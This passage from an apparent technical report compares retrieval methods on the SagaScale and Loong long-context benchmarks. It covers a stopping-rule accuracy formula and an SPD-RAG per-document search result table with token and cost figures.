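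Many SagaScale questions don't require the whole book. Models answered about half of them correctly from three retrieved passages, which total 1,536 tokens, less than 1% of a typical novel in the benchmark. Eight searches can supply at most about 12,300 tokens, or roughly 5% of the novel. Memory may account for some of these correct answers, but no model scored above 11.7% without any text. DeepSeek-R1 was told to write questions that require several pieces of evidence, but those pieces were often easy to find or close together.

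The search program also caused many of the failures after one search. Of the questions that no model answered correctly after one search, 72.6% were answered correctly by at least one model with repeated search. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since many models tried each question, but 72.6% is too high for luck to be the main explanation.

Repeated search also depends on when a model decides to stop. SagaScale's makers describe this with a simple formula. Suppose that after each search a model answers correctly with probability a, answers wrongly with probability e, or searches again. With unlimited searches, its final accuracy is

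a / (a + e).

A cautious model with a = 0.20 and e = 0.10 would reach 67%, while a hasty one with a = 0.25 and e = 0.25 would reach only 50%, although the hasty model would do better if both had just one search. The formula assumes that searches are independent, which is unrealistic because the results of one search affect the next. It still shows that answering too soon can cause a low retrieval score even when the search program works well.

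### SPD-RAG: a separate search of each document

*SPD-RAG*, from March 2026, tested a retrieval method that suits Loong better. One model turns the question into a list of facts to look for. Separate copies of a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then search one document each for those facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro combines their findings into an answer. Every document is searched, even if passages from another one match the question better.

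The test used only 102 English questions from Loong's longest set, and GPT-5 judged the answers. All the other methods in the table used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Questions | Whole input | One search | Repeated search | SPD-RAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotlight locating | 27 | 86.6 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Comparison | 15 | 42.7 | 37.7 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| Clustering | 49 | 67.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 57.2 |
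| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 60.9 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 44.1 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 58.1 |

Gemini scored 35 points lower with one search across all the documents than with the whole input. Searching each document separately recovered 25 of those points, so most of the loss came from how the search worked. The scores for comparison and chain of reasoning are imprecise because those groups are small, but the improvement on clustering is far too large to be due to chance.

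Questions about academic papers account for much of the gap between a single search across all the documents and SPD-RAG, which searches each document separately. The single search scored 15.2 on these questions and SPD-RAG scored 60.0. The questions all concern citations, and a single search can easily miss some of the papers' reference lists. The SPD-RAG paper instead attributes the low score to evidence spread across abstracts, methods and results.

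SPD-RAG processed about 194,000 input tokens per question, compared with 253,000 for the whole input. Some of those 194,000 tokens were instructions or repeated passages, but its models may still have read a large part of each document, so the result does not show that a small part of the text is enough. Its cost was 62% lower mainly because a cheaper model read most of the text.

Belcak and colleagues' tests of file search are stronger evidence that retrieval can work on Loong, because both models they tested scored higher when they chose which passages to read than when they were given all the text.
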